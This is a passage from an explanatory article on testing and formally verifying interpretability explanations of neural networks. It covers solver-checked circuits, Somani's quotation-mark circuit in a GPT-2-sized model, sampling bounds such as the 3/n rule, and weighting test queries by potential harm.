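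In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to other small networks, which combine two reorderings of five objects into one. Earlier researchers had given two conflicting accounts of how such networks work, but neither gave a useful guarantee when Wu, Jaburi and colleagues turned it into a proof. Their own account gave a proof that ran three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. A false explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because the program checks the explanation against the weights and gives a low accuracy bound if they don't fit.

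*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studied networks that add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. Earlier accounts had left the MLP unexplained. The researchers showed that the MLP approximates an integral by summing many small pieces, and they used this to bound its error without running every input.

### Checking every case in a declared domain

If a domain is small enough, a tester can check every case in it. For a larger or continuous domain, a tester can sometimes use a *solver*, a program that tries either to prove that no case violates a claim or to find one that does. The solver may run out of time before it does either.

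*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* used a solver to compare circuits with small image-recognition networks. The researchers joined each network and its circuit into one larger network with a shared input, so the solver could compare the two outputs under every small change to a set of images. When they chose circuits by testing sample images, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits passed the solver's check, depending on the data set. When they used the solver to check each step of the search, all the circuits passed and were only slightly larger. The search then took 3 to 50 minutes on average, instead of less than a second.

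In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) attempted exact verification in a language model the size of GPT-2 small. The model was a GPT-2 variant with simpler attention and MLP functions, and Somani first removed its layer normalisation, which is hard for a solver to handle. The two tasks were to close a quotation with the right mark (single or double) and to close a bracket with the right type (square or curly). Somani initially looked for circuits in the trained model and tested each one on fresh prompts, then added those prompts to the set used to choose the next circuit.

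| Prompts used to choose the bracket circuit | Fresh prompts | Correct on fresh prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 247 |
| 512 | 256 | 255 |
| 768 | 512 | 512 |

The circuit in the top row was correct on all 256 prompts used to choose it. The 3/n rule, applied to those prompts, would give an upper bound of 1.2% on the error rate, but the circuit failed on 3.5% of the fresh prompts. The circuit in the bottom row made no mistakes, but only because it kept all 144 of the model's attention heads, so it explained very little.

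For quotation marks, the search found a circuit with 17 connections that was correct on 511 of 512 fresh prompts. Somani then stopped looking for an exact circuit in the existing model and built one, which took several steps:

1. Replace two attention heads with short programs that choose which tokens to attend to.
2. Retrain only the weights that carry information through those two heads, and freeze everything else.
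3. Search the altered model for a circuit.

The resulting circuit has three connections, which run from the input tokens to the first MLP, from there to one of the program heads, and from that head to the output. The circuit produced the correct quotation mark on all 1,280 prompts in the declared domain, half of which needed a single mark and half a double one. Removing any one connection made it fail on 640 prompts.

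Anyone could confirm the 1,280 correct answers by running the prompts. The formal method also proves that altering every number in the circuit's final residual stream by up to 0.01, in any combination, can't change which mark the circuit scores highest. There are infinitely many such changes, so they couldn't all be tested individually. The check took about 67 seconds.

Somani verified a circuit in a version of the model that had been rebuilt and then calibrated to work on these 1,280 prompts. He does not claim that the original model contains the same circuit or that its attention heads follow the programs. Before any retraining, the model still chose the right mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts with both of the selected heads disabled, which is evidence that the original could do the task another way.

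The guarantee is also limited to the 1,280 prompts in the domain. The solver found a counterexample outside them, among very short artificial inputs, and Somani kept it on record to show the limit of the claim. The 3/n rule can't extend the result to new prompts either, because Somani used all 1,280 to build the circuit.

In a separate experiment, a solver found a disagreement that the data set missed. Somani proposed a short program as an explanation of a different quotation circuit, and the program agreed with every example in the data. The solver, run on a small network fitted to the circuit's answers, returned an input of an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark. The program closed the quotation with a double mark, but the circuit used a single one.

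As with the Discrete Transformer, the result is most useful to someone who can deploy the rebuilt model. Explaining the original would still require a separate test of how often the two models agree.

### Weighting queries by harm

None of these methods can remove every possible disagreement from a large model, so testers have to decide which ones matter most. Ordinary coverage counts every disagreement equally. If h(q) is the harm that would result from relying on the surrogate when it is wrong about query q, the expected harm per query is

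expected harm = average over q ~ Q of h(q) · wrong(q)

where wrong(q) is 1 if the surrogate and model disagree on q and 0 if they agree.

Suppose a bank loses $20,000 each time the income rule leads it to overlook a 7Q applicant. With one such applicant in 10,000, the expected loss is $2 per applicant. Another surrogate handles 7Q correctly but sets the income threshold slightly too high, so it misjudges 2% of applicants, at a cost of $50 each. Its expected loss is $1 per applicant, half that of the income rule, even though its coverage is 98% rather than 99.99%.

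Testers can build these weights into the sample by drawing each query with probability proportional to its natural frequency times its potential harm. The 3/n rule then gives an upper limit on the share of total potential harm that falls on disagreements. If a 7Q application has 1,000 times the weight of any other, it makes up about one test in eleven. A sample of 50 would then miss the code less than 1% of the time, while a sample of 1,000 applications drawn at their natural frequency would miss it about 90% of the time.

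This works only if the tester can recognise a high-stakes query without already knowing that the surrogate fails on it. A bank can give more weight to large loans, and a hospital to decisions about dangerous drugs. But if 7Q applications look like ordinary requests for ordinary amounts, the tester would have no reason to sample them more often.

Clean tests also give little reassurance when a single error could do great harm. If an error could cost up to $1 million, 3,000 clean tests on natural queries still allow an expected loss of up to $1,000 per query. Lowering that limit to $1 would take about 3 million clean tests, or a proof that covers the costly cases.

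The direction of an error can also matter. Wrongly predicting that a model will refuse a dangerous request is usually worse than wrongly predicting that it will comply. Similarly, underestimating how often something goes wrong can leave a danger unnoticed, while overestimating it may only waste effort. Parulekar and Liu propose a measure of error with an adjustable penalty for underestimates. At one setting, an estimate ten times too low is penalised as heavily as one ten times too high. At a stricter setting, which matches the measure Wu and Hilton used, the low estimate is penalised almost five times as heavily as the high one.

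The choice of penalty changed which method did best. With equal penalties, Parulekar and Liu's method beat quadratic logit decomposition on two of the three models and tied on the other. When underestimates were penalised more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition won because it tends to overestimate. A tester deciding whether a model is safe to release might reasonably prefer a less accurate method that errs on the side of caution.
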